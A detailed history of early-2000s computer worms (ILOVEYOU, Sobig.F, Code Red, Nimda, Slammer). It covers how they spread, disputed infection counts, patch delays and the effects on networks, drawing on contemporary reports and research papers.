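ILOVEYOU arrived with that word as its subject line and an attachment called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.VBS. The attachment could be mistaken for a text file, but the last three letters marked it as a script. The worm mailed itself to every entry in every address book of Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, whereas Melissa had stopped at 50. It also started on a Thursday, while Melissa's first day was followed by a weekend. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO's testimony to the Senate (Brock, 2000), gives these two differences as reasons ILOVEYOU spread faster. The Veterans Health Administration received 7 million ILOVEYOU messages in a week, compared with 750,000 during the whole Melissa episode.

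According to Time, the worm emerged in Hong Kong and moved west as people arrived at work. A software company's representative told Computerworld (*Love Letter Worm Rated Most Damaging Ever*) that Australia suffered less than Europe or North America, probably because many offices had closed for the day before the messages arrived, and that China and Japan were on holiday that week. The table combines Brock's chronology for 4 May with the first count in CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2000-04 Love Letter Worm* (2000).

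| Eastern US | Western Europe | Hong Kong | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 a.m. | 9:00 a.m. | 3:00 p.m. | A US warning center for financial firms alerts its members |
| 5:45 a.m. | 11:45 a.m. | 5:45 p.m. | A company tells the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center |
| 6:40 a.m. | 12:40 p.m. | 6:40 p.m. | The Pentagon's network defense task force learns of an infection |
| 7:45 a.m. | 1:45 p.m. | 7:45 p.m. | The FBI center notifies the office that warns civilian agencies |
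| 11:00 a.m. | 5:00 p.m. | 11:00 p.m. | The FBI center posts a short public alert |
| 2:00 p.m. | 8:00 p.m. | 2:00 a.m. Friday | CERT/CC has reports of more than 300,000 affected systems |
| 6:00 p.m. | midnight | 6:00 a.m. Friday | The reports cover more than 420,000 |
| 10:00 p.m. | 4:00 a.m. Friday | 10:00 a.m. Friday | The FBI center publishes advice on what to do |

The time difference gave American agencies several hours in which a warning could have helped, but most never got one. The FBI center spent two of those hours looking for confirmation, which was not unreasonable when antivirus companies were identifying 20 to 30 new viruses a day and most were harmless. Of 20 agencies that GAO questioned, 12 first heard of the worm from their own users and only two from the federal warning office. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did get a warning from a vendor, at 7:46 a.m., and its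 staff limited the size of what could pass through the firewall until they had updated their antivirus software.

Seven of the 20 agencies escaped widespread infection, largely because they used mail software other than Outlook. The others typically lost email for a day or less, but some took longer to recover. The Department of Veterans Affairs shut its mail down for 24 hours, according to Nextgov's *Security sentries late on Love alert* (2000). The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million copies of the worm, and mail in parts of the department was disrupted for as long as six days. Victims outside the US government included Ford, AT&T and the British Parliament.

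Many administrators filtered out messages with "ILOVEYOU" in the subject line. Some of these filters also discarded warnings that named the worm, and they missed copies with other subjects, such as "Mother's Day" or "Joke". Such variants were easy to make because every victim received the worm's source code. The source code also helped antivirus specialists, who needed about 10 minutes to write an update, according to Kaspersky's *More information of the loveletter story*. Getting updates to customers took longer, and the Department of Agriculture waited until after 1 p.m. for one because it was competing with all its vendor's other customers.

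Unlike Melissa, ILOVEYOU had a destructive payload. It searched the machine and shared network drives for picture, video and music files and tried to replace them with copies of itself. Anyone who later opened one of these files ran the worm again. Because the worm overwrote the files instead of deleting them, CERT/CC warned that recovery would be difficult and perhaps impossible. NASA found at least 1,000 damaged files and could restore only some of them from backups.

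The worm also tried to install a program that stole passwords and sent them to Manila, which helped police there identify its author, a young hacker named de Guzman. IT Brew's *The not so lovable computer virus that changed cybersecurity forever* (2025) recounts that the authorities had to let him go because Philippine law did not yet cover computer crime. The United States, by contrast, had convicted Morris under a law passed two years before his worm.

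### Where the 45 million came from

Histories often say that ILOVEYOU infected 45 or 50 million computers. Halstead and Righetti, for example, list about 50 million and cite a trade article from 2020. The number probably comes from Computer Economics, a research firm in California. On 5 May 2000 its analyst Samir Bhavnani told Voice of America that about 45 million people had received the email, according to a script kept by the Federation of American Scientists (2000). Recipients who deleted the email were not infected, but in June SunWorld (2000) was already describing the 45 million as victims, although it doubted that the total could have risen from 1 million in a day.

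Estimates of actual infections were much lower. One security firm estimated that 1 million computers were infected, according to Computerworld's *IT in Crosshairs of Virus, Attacks* (2000), and Kaspersky cites a figure of about 3 million from news agencies. By 8 May, CERT/CC had received reports of more than 500,000 affected systems at over 650 sites.

A survey by the Pew Research Center (2000) allows a rough check. Among Americans who had been online for more than three years, 24 percent had received the message and 6 percent had been infected. Applying those rates to all 84 million American email users gives about 20 million recipients and 5 million infections. Both figures are too high, because newer users were much less likely to receive the message. A worldwide total of 45 million recipients is therefore believable, but 45 million infections is not, because at least 40 million of them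 would have had to be outside the United States. A few million infections is a reasonable guess, though nobody measured the number and some people may not have known whether their machines were infected.

### Sobig.F and the spammers

Sobig.F, the sixth version of the Sobig worm, began to spread in August 2003. From 18 August to the end of the month, it accounted for 87 percent of the email sent to CERT/CC's public address, or one infected message every 8.6 seconds. *The Economist* estimated that Sobig.F sent one in every 16 messages on the internet. These figures are a poor guide to the number of infected computers, because the worm could send several messages at once and a single machine could produce many.

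Sobig.E, the version before Sobig.F, already collected addresses from places on the computer other than the address book, including saved web pages. It put one of the stolen addresses in the sender's field, so a recipient who complained would write to the wrong person. SANS's *NewsBites* (2003) noted that mail systems that automatically answered infected messages added to the traffic during the Sobig.F outbreak.

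MessageLabs, a British mail security company, believed that spammers had designed Sobig.E to harvest addresses. Spammers could also use infected home computers to send untraceable junk mail. A *Business Week* article in the House hearing record, published days before Sobig.F appeared, described this theory but reported no concrete evidence yet that machines infected with Sobig.E were sending spam. Halstead and Righetti, writing much later, say that the worm did use infected machines to distribute spam, though they mark the financial motive with a question mark.

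Sobig.F's design is consistent with a planned series of releases. CERT/CC's *W32/Sobig.F Worm* gives 10 September as the date the worm was expected to stop spreading, after which a successor could have replaced it. Infected machines were also due to download further code from one of 20 servers on the afternoon of 22 August. Security researchers, Microsoft and the FBI got at least 16 of the servers blocked or taken offline in time. Estimates of Sobig's cost at the November House hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

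### Which worm stopped the trains?

At about 1:15 a.m. on 20 August 2003, a worm disrupted the computers of CSX, a railroad that ran through 23 states in the eastern United States. Signals went dark and trains stopped. According to a local news report reprinted by BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, the failure affected 6,500 commuters. Virginia Railway Express canceled six of its 12 trains in the morning rush hour, and ten Amtrak trains ran between 40 minutes and six hours late. Many key systems were working again by midday.

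RISI's *Online Incident Database* lists the case under Sobig, but CSX Transportation did not name Sobig in its statement that day. It blamed a worm "similar to those that have infected the systems of other major companies". The worm had disrupted the telecommunications network that signaling and dispatching relied on. CSX said the signal system itself was not the source of the trouble.

Contemporary reports disagreed about which worm was responsible. CBS News' *Virus Disrupts Train Signals* mentioned Sobig only as background, which may be how Sobig became linked to the incident. SANS wrote that the worm's identity was unclear. A trade newsletter, The Railroad Week in Review (2003), blamed a variant of Blaster, a scanning worm that had appeared earlier that month. A list copied on a personal blog, Evil Genius Chronicles' *Sobig* (2003), cited the Associated Press as saying it was Nachi. The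 newsletter and the list may well refer to the same worm, since Nachi exploited the same Windows flaw as Blaster.

Nachi also explains the failure better. Few people open email attachments at 1:15 in the morning, but a scanning worm can spread at any hour without anyone's help. A mass-mailing worm also overloads mail servers first, whereas a scanning worm can flood an internal network directly. No published investigation has established which worm was responsible, but the case is weak evidence for what an email worm could do to a railroad.

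## Code Red and Nimda, 2001

On 18 June 2001 Microsoft announced a buffer overflow in Internet Information Services (IIS), its web server software, and released a patch for it. A worm called Code Red began to exploit the flaw on 12 July, 24 days after the patch, but spread slowly because of a programming error. A corrected version appeared on 19 July, 31 days after the patch, and infected about 359,000 hosts in less than 14 hours. Code Red scanned for web servers and infected them directly, without anyone having to open a message.

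Two worms had already attacked Linux machines in a similar way that year. In January, Ramen exploited a file-transfer program on two versions of Red Hat Linux. In March, Lion exploited BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Both spread only to a limited extent, according to *Code-Red* by Moore and colleagues, the main study of the summer's outbreak.

### The flaw and its patch

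Microsoft (2001) released the patch with its bulletin on 18 June, not on 26 June as Moore and colleagues state. The bulletin's revision history has no entry for 26 June. A mailing-list post, *IIS Security Tip, was FW* (2001), preserves the copy that Microsoft emailed on the afternoon of 18 June. The head of SurveyMonkey had forwarded it with a note that he had just fixed his own server.

The paper's other dates are also inconsistent. It says the second version started on 19 July, "29 days" after the flaw was discovered and four days after the first version was detected. But 29 days after 18 June is 17 July. That date appears in the conclusions of an earlier report by Moore and Shannon (2001), *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, so they apparently corrected the date later and forgot to update the intervals.

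The security firm eEye had found the flaw in a component of IIS that handled search requests. The component did not check the length of the web address in a request, so a long address could overflow a memory buffer before the component checked whether the sender had permission. An attacker could take complete control of the machine, even if nobody used its search function. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, so an owner who had never set up a website could still be vulnerable.

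Administrators who could not install the patch could cut the component off from incoming requests, but Windows restored the connection whenever someone added or removed a system component. The patch required a particular earlier update on Windows NT, and Microsoft apparently had no version for the original release of Windows 2000 until 21 August.

### How a fixed seed slowed the first version

Each copy of Code Red ran 100 tasks in parallel. According to Staniford and colleagues, 99 of them tried randomly generated addresses and the last sometimes defaced the server's web pages. Computers usually calculate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The first version of Code Red used fixed seeds, so every infected machine started at the beginning of the same lists of addresses and tried them in the same order. Newly infected machines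 repeated earlier attempts, and only the machine furthest along the lists could reach new addresses. The number of infected hosts therefore grew by a roughly steady amount instead of doubling.

Machines near the start of the lists were affected most, because every newly infected computer probed them. Code Red existed only in memory, so restarting a computer removed it, but an unpatched machine near the start was soon infected again.

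The mistake helped researchers work out where the outbreak had probably started. Moore and colleagues noticed that suspicious hosts were all probing the same 23 addresses in the network telescope at the University of California, San Diego. They rebuilt the worm's number generator from eEye's analysis, and it produced the same 23 addresses. The first three hosts to probe the telescope did not appear in any of the sequences they calculated, so the worm could not have found them itself, and somebody had probably infected them by hand. One was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one in Atlanta and one in Foshan, in China's Guangdong province.

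GAO told Congress that the worm was believed to have started at a university in Guangdong, China, and the pages it defaced read "Hacked by Chinese!" But anyone could have written that message or broken into a computer in Guangdong. CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms* finds no evidence for or against Chinese involvement. eEye's two analysts named the worm after Code Red, the soft drink they drank while working through the night.

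### Counting the hosts of 19 July

The second version gave each copy a different seed. CAIDA treats this as the only change and so assumes that the new version also defaced pages. GAO, Staniford and colleagues, and a 26 July advisory from CERT/CC (2001) report that the defacements had stopped, which removed the most obvious sign of infection.

The San Diego telescope picked up the new version at about 10:00 UTC, or 6 a.m. in the eastern United States. (Times in this section are UTC unless stated otherwise.) The worm spread exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30, and at its peak it infected more than 2,000 new hosts a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight because it was programmed to scan only from the 1st to the 19th of each month.

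The worm also disrupted the measurement. At 16:30 the university began filtering the worm's traffic to relieve campus congestion, and this cut off the telescope. For the rest of the day Moore and colleagues had only samples from the filtering router and records from two much smaller blocks of addresses at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A gap in the samples from 16:51 to 17:21 produced a false spike of 7,700 new hosts in one minute.

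They counted a host only after it had probed at least two unused addresses, because some denial-of-service attacks forge a random sender's address on every packet, and a forged address is unlikely to turn up twice. This rule caused little delay, since at the observed rate of about 11 probes a second, an infected host would hit the full telescope twice within about 47 seconds on average. Ordinary scanning added between 100 and 600 hosts every two hours, too few to matter.

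### Fitting the model to July

Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to the number of probes arriving each hour at the Chemical Abstracts Service, which indexes research in chemistry. In the best fit, the contact rate K was 1.8 per hour and half of the vulnerable hosts were infected by 16:54. With 359,000 hosts, the model's maximum infection rate, N·K/4, is about 2,700 a minute. That is consistent with the telescope data, which showed more than 2,000 new infections a minute by the time the telescope lost its full view, 24 minutes before the halfway point.

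A K of 1.8 means that the number of infected hosts doubled about every 23 minutes. But the standard study of the Slammer worm, published in 2003 by a group that included Moore and Staniford, gives Code Red a doubling time of about 37 minutes, which implies a K of only 1.12. The two values predict quite different outbreaks:

| Starting from one infected host | K = 1.8 per hour | K = 1.12 per hour |
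|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Time to infect half | 7.1 hours | 11.4 hours |
| Time to infect 99% | 9.7 hours | 15.5 hours |

The July observations fit the shorter doubling time better. The worm reached the halfway point 6.9 hours after the first sightings at about 10:00, and the probe rate leveled off a few hours before midnight. With a doubling time of 37 minutes, about 150 machines would already have been infected at 10:00. An attacker could have infected that many to start the outbreak, but nobody reported this.

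The scanning rate is harder to reconcile with the fit. With 11 scans a second and 359,000 vulnerable hosts, the formula K = rN/2^32 gives a K of 3.3 per hour, almost twice the fitted value. One possible reason is that some of the 11 probes were repeats to the same address, since TCP resends an opening packet that gets no reply. Some attempts on vulnerable machines may also have failed, and some of the 359,000 were presumably switched off for part of the day.

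### The attack on the White House

At midnight UTC, 8 p.m. in Washington, the infected machines were due to start flooding the White House website. The White House moved the site to the next numerical address, changing the final number from 91 to 92, according to Nextgov's *White House foils computer worm* (2001). The worm contained the old address instead of the site's name, so it could not find the new one. Christopher Woodfield explained on a mailing list for network operators that administrators then needed only to discard traffic to the old address. The worm sent nothing unless a web server answered there, so it went dormant when it could not connect.

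CBS News reported that Whitehouse.gov neither failed nor slowed down. A spokeswoman told ABC News only that the White House had taken "preventative measures" (*'Code Red' Virus Aims at Whitehouse.gov*).

The scanning did more harm than the planned attack. Many routers, printers and other devices had small built-in web servers for adjusting their settings from a browser. The worm could not infect these devices, but its unusual request crashed some of them. Cisco (2001) reported that its 600-series routers for DSL, a type of home broadband, stopped forwarding traffic after a single scan. Heavy scanning could also corrupt the memory of one of its switches, which then needed a restart. GAO mentions outages among customers of Qwest's high-speed internet service across the United States. Failing routers may have caused them, though GAO does not say so.

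GAO also lists delayed packages at FedEx and infections at Hotmail. The Pentagon briefly shut its public websites, and the Treasury's Financial Management Service disconnected from the internet. Moore and Shannon noted that the worm infected Microsoft's site for distributing updates. Scanning was so heavy on 19 July that the worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

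Code Red deleted nothing, although its access to infected machines would have let it erase every infected disk. In SDSC's *CAIDA Network Researchers Track the Worldwide Spread of the "Code Red" Worm* (2001), a security manager at the university in San Diego described it as written "for maximum annoyance but minimum damage".

### The return on 1 August

Code Red's date check allowed it to start scanning again on 1 August. Maiffret (2001), one of the eEye analysts, warned that the whole process would start over, though other experts disagreed about what infected machines would do when the month changed. The worm did spread again, because machines with wrong clocks had kept scanning after 19 July and reinfected others as soon as the date allowed.

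By midnight at the end of 1 August, the telescope had recorded about 275,000 infected addresses. Growth was slower than in July. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of about 0.7 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 59 minutes. Because the worm had not changed, they attributed the slower growth to fewer vulnerable machines and concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the machines that had been vulnerable. The ratio of the July and August values of K would imply about 60 percent.

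The 275,000 addresses amount to 77 percent of July's count, which suggests far fewer repairs, but address counts may overstate the number of infected computers. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues recorded two million infected addresses but never saw more than 143,000 active in any ten-minute period. They suspected that many computers had been counted several times because providers kept changing their addresses.

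To test this explanation, the researchers compared, for each small network, the total number of infected addresses over the two weeks with the largest number active in any two hours. In some networks the numbers were equal, so nobody's address had changed. In many others the total was several times larger, up to about 15 times. They concluded that counts of addresses were unreliable over periods longer than 24 hours. Shared addresses make the count too low, but the researchers could not measure by how much.

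Changing addresses probably inflated the one-day count as well. The telescope recorded 29,710 new addresses in its busiest hour on 1 August. If that was the model's maximum hourly rate, N·K/4, and K was 0.7, the vulnerable population N was about 170,000. CERT/CC's estimate for August was about 150,000, according to *Excerpts* (2001), a State Department collection of official statements. So roughly half of the machines infected in July were probably still vulnerable when the worm returned. For the same reason, the figure of 975,000 infected servers that GAO quotes from Computer Economics looks far too high.

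### Who installed the patch, and when

Moore and colleagues also measured patching directly. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, they chose 10,000 of the 359,000 July addresses at random and contacted them to see whether the server had the patch. During the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5 percent a day.

Code Red received heavy publicity in late July. CERT/CC warned on 26 July that the worm would probably reach nearly all vulnerable systems by 2 August. On 30 July the FBI and industry officials publicly urged administrators to install the patch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Code Red’ Unleashed on the Web*. The same day, claffy (2001) told network operators in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* that patching was as slow as her group had feared, especially among customers of cable companies. She asked whether providers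 could block web traffic to vulnerable customers, but noted that this might prevent those customers from downloading the patch.

The patched share rose quickly, from 32 to 64 percent, only after the worm had returned. The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center nevertheless credited the publicity with having "significantly blunted" the August outbreak, citing more than a million patches applied within a week. That is nearly three times the number of hosts infected in July, so most of the patches must have gone to machines that had not been infected then. The surge in downloads also spanned the whole week of 30 July, including the first days of the new outbreak, so the worm's return may have led more people to patch than the warnings did.

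The survey's count of patched machines probably left out some that were no longer vulnerable from outside. Many addresses refused the connection or gave no answer, possibly because the owner had switched off the web server or the provider was filtering traffic. This would help explain why the survey counted only 32 percent of machines as patched when the growth of the outbreak suggested that about half were out of the worm's reach.

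Repair rates varied widely between countries:

| Country | Share of hosts infected on 19 July | Patched by 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.3% | 66% |
| United States | 43.9% | 60% |
| Canada | 3.5% | 58% |
| Germany | 3.3% | 56% |
| Netherlands | 2.2% | 46% |
| Japan | 2.3% | 39% |
| Australia | 2.4% | 37% |
| South Korea | 10.6% | 20% |
| Taiwan | 4.2% | 15% |
| China | 5.1% | 13% |

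Moore and colleagues blamed slow patching on poor communication with countries where people did not speak English. Australia does not fit this explanation, since it did worse than Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Language may still have mattered in Korea, Taiwan and China, but the survey cannot separate its effect from that of other differences, such as who ran the machines. Patching also varied by type of institution. By 14 August, 81 percent of machines at .edu addresses, mostly American universities, had the patch, compared with 56 percent at .com addresses.

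### Owners who did not know they had a web server

Code Red attacked web server software, but few of the infected machines seem to have been working web servers. Moore and colleagues classified the hosts infected in early August by their registered names, which often reveal the type of connection. Broadband customers made up 12 percent and dial-up customers 9 percent, while only 0.5 percent could be identified as web servers. More than half had no registered name.

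In each time zone, the number of infected hosts rose sharply at around 8 in the morning and fell in the afternoon and evening, with a slight dip at weekends. Companies leave their public web servers on at night, so these were probably office computers whose users did not know that IIS was running and so had no reason to read security bulletins about it.

Moore and colleagues conclude that the worm mainly hit home users and small businesses. The hosts' names support this for only about a fifth of them, and the daily cycle suggests office computers, since people tend to use home computers in the evening. The worm also infected large organizations, and the networks with the most infected machines, as many as 200 at once, belonged to Microsoft.

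### Code Red II

On Saturday 4 August an unrelated worm, named after the text "CodeRedII" in its code, began to exploit the same flaw. It worked properly only on Windows 2000 and crashed machines running Windows NT.

Code Red II mostly targeted addresses close to its host's. It picked one in eight of its targets from the whole internet, half from addresses that shared the first of the four numbers in its host's address, and three in eight from addresses that shared the first two. Sharing two numbers narrowed the search to a block of 65,536 addresses, often belonging to one organization. If such a block contained 100 vulnerable machines, one address in 655 would lead to a victim, compared with about one in 12,000 on the internet as a whole in July. Nearby machines also tend to have faster connections to each other, and once the worm had got past a company's firewall, it could search the network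 inside.

Local scanning makes both the telescope and the simple model unreliable. Code Red II ran at least three times as many scanning tasks as Code Red, but the telescope recorded no rise in probes because most of them stayed within the infected machine's own part of the network. On cable and DSL networks, the local traffic was heavy enough to cause outages.

The worm installed a backdoor, a hidden way for anyone who knew of it to run commands on the machine. It did not deface or attack websites. Within days the Federal Computer Incident Response Center, which coordinated security for US civilian agencies, had reports of attackers trying to use these backdoors for denial-of-service attacks. Restarting and patching a machine was no longer enough, because an intruder might have left something else behind. The center advised owners to erase the disk and reinstall everything, even on machines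 that had only been unpatched while the worm was circulating.

CAIDA and GAO differ on when Code Red II began scanning from an infected computer. CAIDA says the worm waited a day, restarted the computer and then began to scan. GAO says it scanned at once, and that the restart a day or two later cleared it from memory but left the backdoor. GAO's account fits better with the worm's rapid spread over its first weekend. Code Red II shut itself down on 1 October as designed, but its backdoors remained, and another worm was already using them.

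### Nimda's five routes

Nimda, whose name is "admin" spelled backwards, appeared on 18 September, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, said there was no evidence of a connection.

Code Red had a single way in, whereas CERT/CC's *CA-2001-26* (2001) lists five for Nimda:

- It mailed itself to addresses it found on the infected computer.
- It copied itself into shared folders on the local network.
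- It altered the pages of infected web servers so that visitors' browsers downloaded it.
- It scanned for IIS servers with a flaw that let a web request reach programs outside the folders meant for the public.
- It looked for backdoors left by Code Red II and by sadmind, another worm of 2001.

Nimda's routes reinforced one another. A company could block scans at its firewall and still let the worm in by email, or through one employee who visited an infected website. Once inside, it could spread through shared folders and attack web servers that the firewall had protected from Code Red. Because of a flaw in Internet Explorer, which many mail programs used to display messages, just previewing the email could run the attachment (CERT/CC, 2001). The worm repeated its mailing every ten days.

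None of these flaws was new. CERT/CC had published advisories on the email flaw and the web server flaw before its advisory on the flaw that Code Red exploited. Both flaws had patches, but a company that had installed only the patch for Code Red was still exposed.

At the Berkeley laboratory, probes from Nimda rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second within half an hour. *Is BGP Update Storm a Sign of Trouble* (Roughan, Li and colleagues, 2006) reports that the worldwide outbreak started just before 12:00 and peaked at about 19:00 with 160,000 infected hosts. CERT/CC mailed its first advisory on the worm, *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001), at 23:31, about four and a half hours after the peak. Mail filters that recognized known worms could not stop Nimda until their makers had analyzed it.

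Much higher totals circulated, including one of more than a million infected computers, which Swartz (2001) reported in *Nimba called most serious Net attack on business* without giving a source. The count of 160,000 is probably too low because it would miss many machines that Nimda reached inside company networks, and no published count establishes how many of those there were.

PBS NewsHour's *Computer Worm Infects Internet* (2001) reports that Nimda infected Yahoo's internal network but not its public site, knocked major sports sites in Norway offline and led a Japanese credit union to close its website. The Swedish government isolated some of its computers. Swartz lists Siemens and General Electric among the companies hit. In Fairfax County, Virginia, the worm shut down several hundred school computers, and the district had to install antivirus software on 70,000 machines before it could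 repair the system. The market research firm Gartner advised businesses to replace IIS immediately, while other experts thought switching would cause more disruption than patching.

### Effects on the wider internet

GAO reported that the Code Red worms had slowed internet service. Individual networks certainly had trouble, but it is less clear whether the internet as a whole did. The day after the first Code Red attack, a monitoring company attributed slowdowns on major links to a train derailment in Baltimore, which had probably damaged fiber-optic cables.

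Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. *Observation and Analysis of BGP Behavior under Stress* found a 30-fold increase in BGP messages at one monitoring point on the day Nimda appeared. Cowie (2001), of the monitoring company Renesys, told network operators that worms had disturbed routing more than power failures or train wrecks had. But more than 40 percent of the messages in the BGP study resulted from how the monitoring worked, and routers also send updates when they are successfully steering traffic around a problem.

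Roughan and colleagues checked whether data still arrived on time during Code Red and Nimda. They used test packets that about 40 measuring stations, mostly in Europe, sent each other throughout the summer of 2001. Neither delays nor packet losses were noticeably higher during the worms than on ordinary days. The stations could not detect problems on customers' DSL lines or inside companies, where most of the reported disruption occurred. The same method detected a clear rise in delays when Slammer struck in January 2003.

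## Slammer, January 2003

In August 2002 Staniford and colleagues forecast a worm that could infect most vulnerable machines on the internet within an hour, perhaps within a few minutes. They called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame. They thought an even faster kind could finish in tens of seconds, too quickly for people to respond. Five months later Slammer, also known as Sapphire, infected more than 90 percent of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes.

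The forecast was based on the contact rate K, which depends on how fast each infected machine scans. Machines infected with Code Red each sent about ten scans a second, but Staniford and colleagues estimated that even a poor connection could carry more than 100 scans a second. A worm that used each connection's full capacity would spread many times faster through the same number of vulnerable machines.

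Some people doubted the forecast, but Bradner (2003), in *Doing better than Andy*, argued that Slammer had vindicated it and even shown it to be too conservative. Slammer's ten minutes was within the range that Staniford and colleagues gave. They were too conservative about the method, because they thought a worm would need better ways of finding targets to spread that fast, whereas Slammer tried random addresses, as Code Red had.

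### The first ten minutes

Slammer exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database software and in the Microsoft SQL Server Desktop Engine (MSDE), a version built into other products. The fullest account is *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), whose six authors include all three forecasters.

The first infections came slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January, half past midnight in New York and 2:30 in the afternoon in Seoul. Times in this section are UTC unless stated otherwise. Moore and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to data from DShield, a project that collects reports of scans from many networks. The best fit had a K of 6.7 per minute and a halfway point at 05:30:09. At that K, the number of infected machines would grow from one to 37,500, half of the usual total, in about 100 seconds, so the worm probably started around 05:28:30.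 A participant in *Level3 routing issues?* (2003), a discussion among network operators, saw the worm's traffic begin at 05:30:08.

In the first minute, the number of infected machines probably doubled about every 6 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the first report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, and nearly every later account repeats this figure. But the same report puts the growth rate, K, at about 7 per minute, which makes the doubling time, ln 2 / K, about 6 seconds. The 8.5 seconds looks like 1/K, the time in which the number grows 2.7-fold. The doubling time of 37 minutes that the same researchers give for Code Red may have a similar origin, since 1/K is 33 minutes for a K of 1.8 per hour.

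After about three minutes, the infected machines together were sending more than 55 million scans a second, or as many probes every 78 seconds as there are addresses on the internet. Because random probes often repeat an address, reaching 90 percent of addresses at that rate takes about three minutes by the usual formula. Moore and colleagues allow ten minutes, which leaves some room for congested networks that the probes could not reach. They inferred the 90 percent figure from the scanning rate because nobody could count infections minute by minute.

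### Bandwidth instead of waiting

Code Red scanned over TCP, so waiting for replies limited its speed. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, Weaver, Staniford and colleagues put that speed at about 6 scans a second. With 99 scanning tasks running at once, each task spent about 16 seconds on an address, nearly all of it waiting, so a faster connection would hardly have helped.

Slammer was 376 bytes long and, with its headers, fitted in a single 404-byte UDP packet that served as both the scan and the infection. Only the capacity of its network connection limited how fast an infected machine could scan. According to Weaver and colleagues, each megabit per second of outgoing capacity allowed about 280 scans a second, so a machine with a 100-megabit connection could send 28,000. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 a second. The average in the early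 phase was about 4,000, equivalent to a connection of about 14 megabits per second.

We can check these numbers with the formula K = rN/2^32. If r is 4,000 scans a second and N is 75,000 vulnerable hosts, K is 0.07 per second and the doubling time is about 10 seconds. That is close to the published 8.5 seconds and somewhat slower than the 6 seconds implied by the fitted K. Random scanning at full bandwidth explains the speed, without an advance list of targets or any other special method.

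| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 4,000 bytes | 404 bytes, in one packet |
| What limited scanning | waiting for replies | bandwidth |
| Scans per second from each host | 6 to 11 | about 4,000 |
| Infected hosts | about 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Fitted K | 1.8 per hour | about 7 per minute |
| Doubling time (ln 2 / K) | 23 minutes | 6 seconds |

Slammer had far fewer vulnerable machines to find than Code Red, so a random scan was less likely to hit one, but its higher scanning rate more than made up for this. Faster scanning also made less common software worth attacking. Before Slammer, a flaw present on 20,000 machines seemed too uncommon to support a scanning worm. At Code Red's 11 scans a second, a worm would take more than three days to infect 99 percent of them, long enough for many owners to react, compared with 13 minutes at 4,000 scans a second.

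Moore and colleagues warned against attributing Slammer's speed to UDP alone. They thought a small worm that used TCP could also be limited by bandwidth, though it would be harder to write.

### Why growth stalled, and why 75,000 is a minimum

For the first 40 seconds or so, Slammer followed the logistic curve closely. Then the rate of probes in the DShield data abruptly leveled off. Slammer slowed earlier than the model predicts because its copies were competing for the same connections and because some networks failed altogether. If one infected server can fill a company's link to the internet, a second one behind the same link doesn't raise the total rate of probes.

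The 75,000 infected machines sent a total of 55 million scans a second, or about 730 each, less than a fifth of the early average. Their combined traffic was nearly 180 gigabits a second. From then on, a network telescope's measurement of total scans no longer showed how many machines were sending them.

Mistakes in the worm also made it difficult to count addresses. Slammer calculated each random number from the previous one, which is a standard method, but its author got part of the calculation wrong. As a result, the numbers fell into separate loops, and each copy tried only the addresses in one loop. Where a copy started depended on how many milliseconds had passed since the computer was last switched on. This varied enough between computers that the copies together covered the whole internet.

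These mistakes did little to slow the worm, unlike the fixed seed in Code Red's first version. But they hid many infected machines from the researchers, because a copy whose loop missed a telescope never sent that telescope anything. The researchers' telescopes were also small, covering the equivalent of one address in 16,384. The best data came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin and stopped after 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

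Researchers recorded 74,856 addresses in the first 30 minutes and called that figure a lower bound. DShield had reports of about 80,000 by 9 a.m. Eastern time, according to Johannes Ullrich in the network operators' discussion. With a growth rate K of 7 per minute and 4,000 scans a second, the formula gives about 125,000 vulnerable hosts. Both inputs are rough, so this is only an estimate, but it suggests that the true total was well above 75,000.

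Nobody found the first machine Slammer infected or identified the worm's author. Three hosts had pointed to Code Red's starting points, but there was no similar clue for Slammer. Its code contained no names or comments, and much of the code came from a published demonstration of the flaw.

### A patch six months old

David Litchfield, of the British firm Next Generation Security Software, discovered the flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 24 July 2002, the date on *Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039*, which Ahmad (2002) forwarded to a security mailing list. Slammer's patch gap was 185 days, compared with 31 for the version of Code Red that spread widely.

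The fix was unusually awkward to install. It had no installer, so administrators had to copy files onto each server by hand. In October, Microsoft (2002) issued a cumulative patch that included the fix, but the patch sometimes interfered with the database, and customers needed a second update at the end of the month to correct that. If they installed the second update after the patch, a dialog box asked whether to overwrite existing files, and they had to answer no because answering yes could replace files belonging to the security patch. The October patch also required an earlier service pack and could not be uninstalled. Microsoft released a version with an installer on 26 January 2003, the day after the outbreak.

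Administrators of important databases had good reason to be wary of such a patch, and they had many others to deal with. Bekker (2002), in *Rollup Patch Issued for SQL Server*, counted five security bulletins for SQL Server in July 2002 alone. By mid-October Microsoft had published 61 bulletins for all its products that year, one more than in the whole of 2001, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Issues 3 Patches 1 Fixes Critical SQL Flaw* (2002).

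Similar names also caused confusion. One operator, Stephen Milton, reported that Slammer had hit several customers who had "SP3" on their machines, although SP3 for SQL Server was supposed to protect them. He later conceded that a customer might have meant SP3 for Windows 2000, a different product.

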